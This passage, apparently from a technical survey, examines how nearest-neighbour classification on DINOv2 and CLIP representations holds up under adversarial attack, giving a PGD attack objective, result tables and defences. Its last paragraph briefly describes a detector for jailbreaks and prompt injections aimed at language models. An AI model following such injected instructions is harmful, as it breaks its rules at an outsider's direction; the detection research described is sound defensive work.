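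When 50 or 75 neighbours vote, those that an approximate search misses rarely matter for an ordinary image, since their replacements usually have the same label. Misses matter more for attacked images because their margins are smaller. In the earlier example of the guarantee for one neighbour, a perturbation left the right-class example up to 5.4 away and the wrong-class one at least 5.6 away. An exact search returns the right label, but a search that accepts anything within 5% of the shortest distance could return the wrong one, so the guarantee no longer holds at its full radius. No study of neighbour votes seems to have measured how often such errors change the label under attack.

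Search errors also give little protection by hiding gradients, because direct attacks don't need a gradient through the search. An attacker who has the training set can use an exact search to choose the examples to aim at.

Attackers can also target the search. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) presents algorithms that still return a valid neighbour when an adversary chooses new queries in response to earlier answers. The classifier can still give the wrong label, because if an attack places an image of a cat among images of dogs in the hidden layer, even a perfect search will return dogs.

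### Self-supervised image encoders

Researchers still use neighbour votes on recent networks, mostly to measure standard accuracy. DINOv2, for example, is a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. *SINDER* (2024), which aims to repair defects in DINOv2, tests the vote on ImageNet without any attack, using 10, 20, 100 and 200 neighbours, and reports the best of the four results.

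No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly attack a class vote among neighbours in such an encoder, though the literature is large and one may have been missed. The closest is *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, which attacks the representation and then measures the effect on image retrieval. The retrieval task is to find other photographs of the same Oxford building, so it relies on neighbours but involves no class vote.

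The attack uses 50 steps of PGD to minimise

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big)$$

where *f* is the encoder and μ is its average representation over a set of training images. It needs no labels, no database and no knowledge of the task. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, and the target image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct photographs come first.

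| DINOv2 encoder | Easy searches, clean | Easy searches, attacked | Hard searches, clean | Hard searches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 21 million weights | 82.1 | 0.6 | 41.4 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B, 85 million | 85.7 | 1.6 | 49.4 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L, 303 million | 87.9 | 1.0 | 53.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-G, 1.1 billion | 85.2 | 7.4 | 52.3 | 4.2 |

The largest encoder resists the attack slightly better, but retrieval fails with all four encoders. The attack is more like a direct attack than a transferred one because it targets the representation that the search uses, although it ignores how the neighbours are ranked.

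A class vote seems unlikely to survive the attack, though it could if the attack moved each image to other examples of its own class. On another dataset, the same kind of attack cut the accuracy of a linear classifier on the smallest encoder from 96.3% to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which parts of the representation it targeted. Keeping the stored images secret may not be a good defence either, since the attack destroyed the ranking without using them.

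Changing the encoder's weights can block a transferred version of the attack. When the attacker used the public DINOv2 encoder, accuracy was 0.2% with the unchanged encoder, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains only small additions to the network, and 92.4% after full retraining for a classification task. These figures come from linear classifiers, and an attacker with the retrained weights could attack the retrained model directly.

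High accuracy under ordinary image changes is no evidence of adversarial robustness. The linear classifier on the smallest encoder kept 95.8% accuracy after heavy JPEG compression, 94.5% after blurring and 88.5% after a 90-degree rotation, but an attack aimed at its output reduced its accuracy to zero.

None of these experiments compares hidden layers, so they can't show whether a transformer's most accurate layer is also its most robust. Later work on the same kind of encoder still focuses on retrieval. *Dithering Defense* (2026) evaluates a defence for DINOv2 on benchmarks including the Oxford photographs, and *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) cites DkNN.

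### Models that also handle text

CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, also classifies by proximity. As *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it compares an image with one text description per class and picks the class with the most similar description. This is a nearest-neighbour rule with one stored vector per class, so there are no training images to outvote a misleading neighbour. The task-agnostic attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 55.95% to 0.03%, which is below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

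Some defences for CLIP still depend on the attacker not knowing about them. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) assumes that the attacker has full access to the original model but doesn't know about the defence, on the grounds that the weights are public while defences usually stay private. The billion-image search looked strongest under the same assumption.

In language models, neighbour searches on hidden states serve a different purpose, which is to detect malicious text. *SALLIE* (2026) proposes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. One of the methods it is compared with uses nearest neighbours. Success at this kind of detection would be weak evidence of adversarial accuracy, which measures whether a slightly altered input keeps its correct label.
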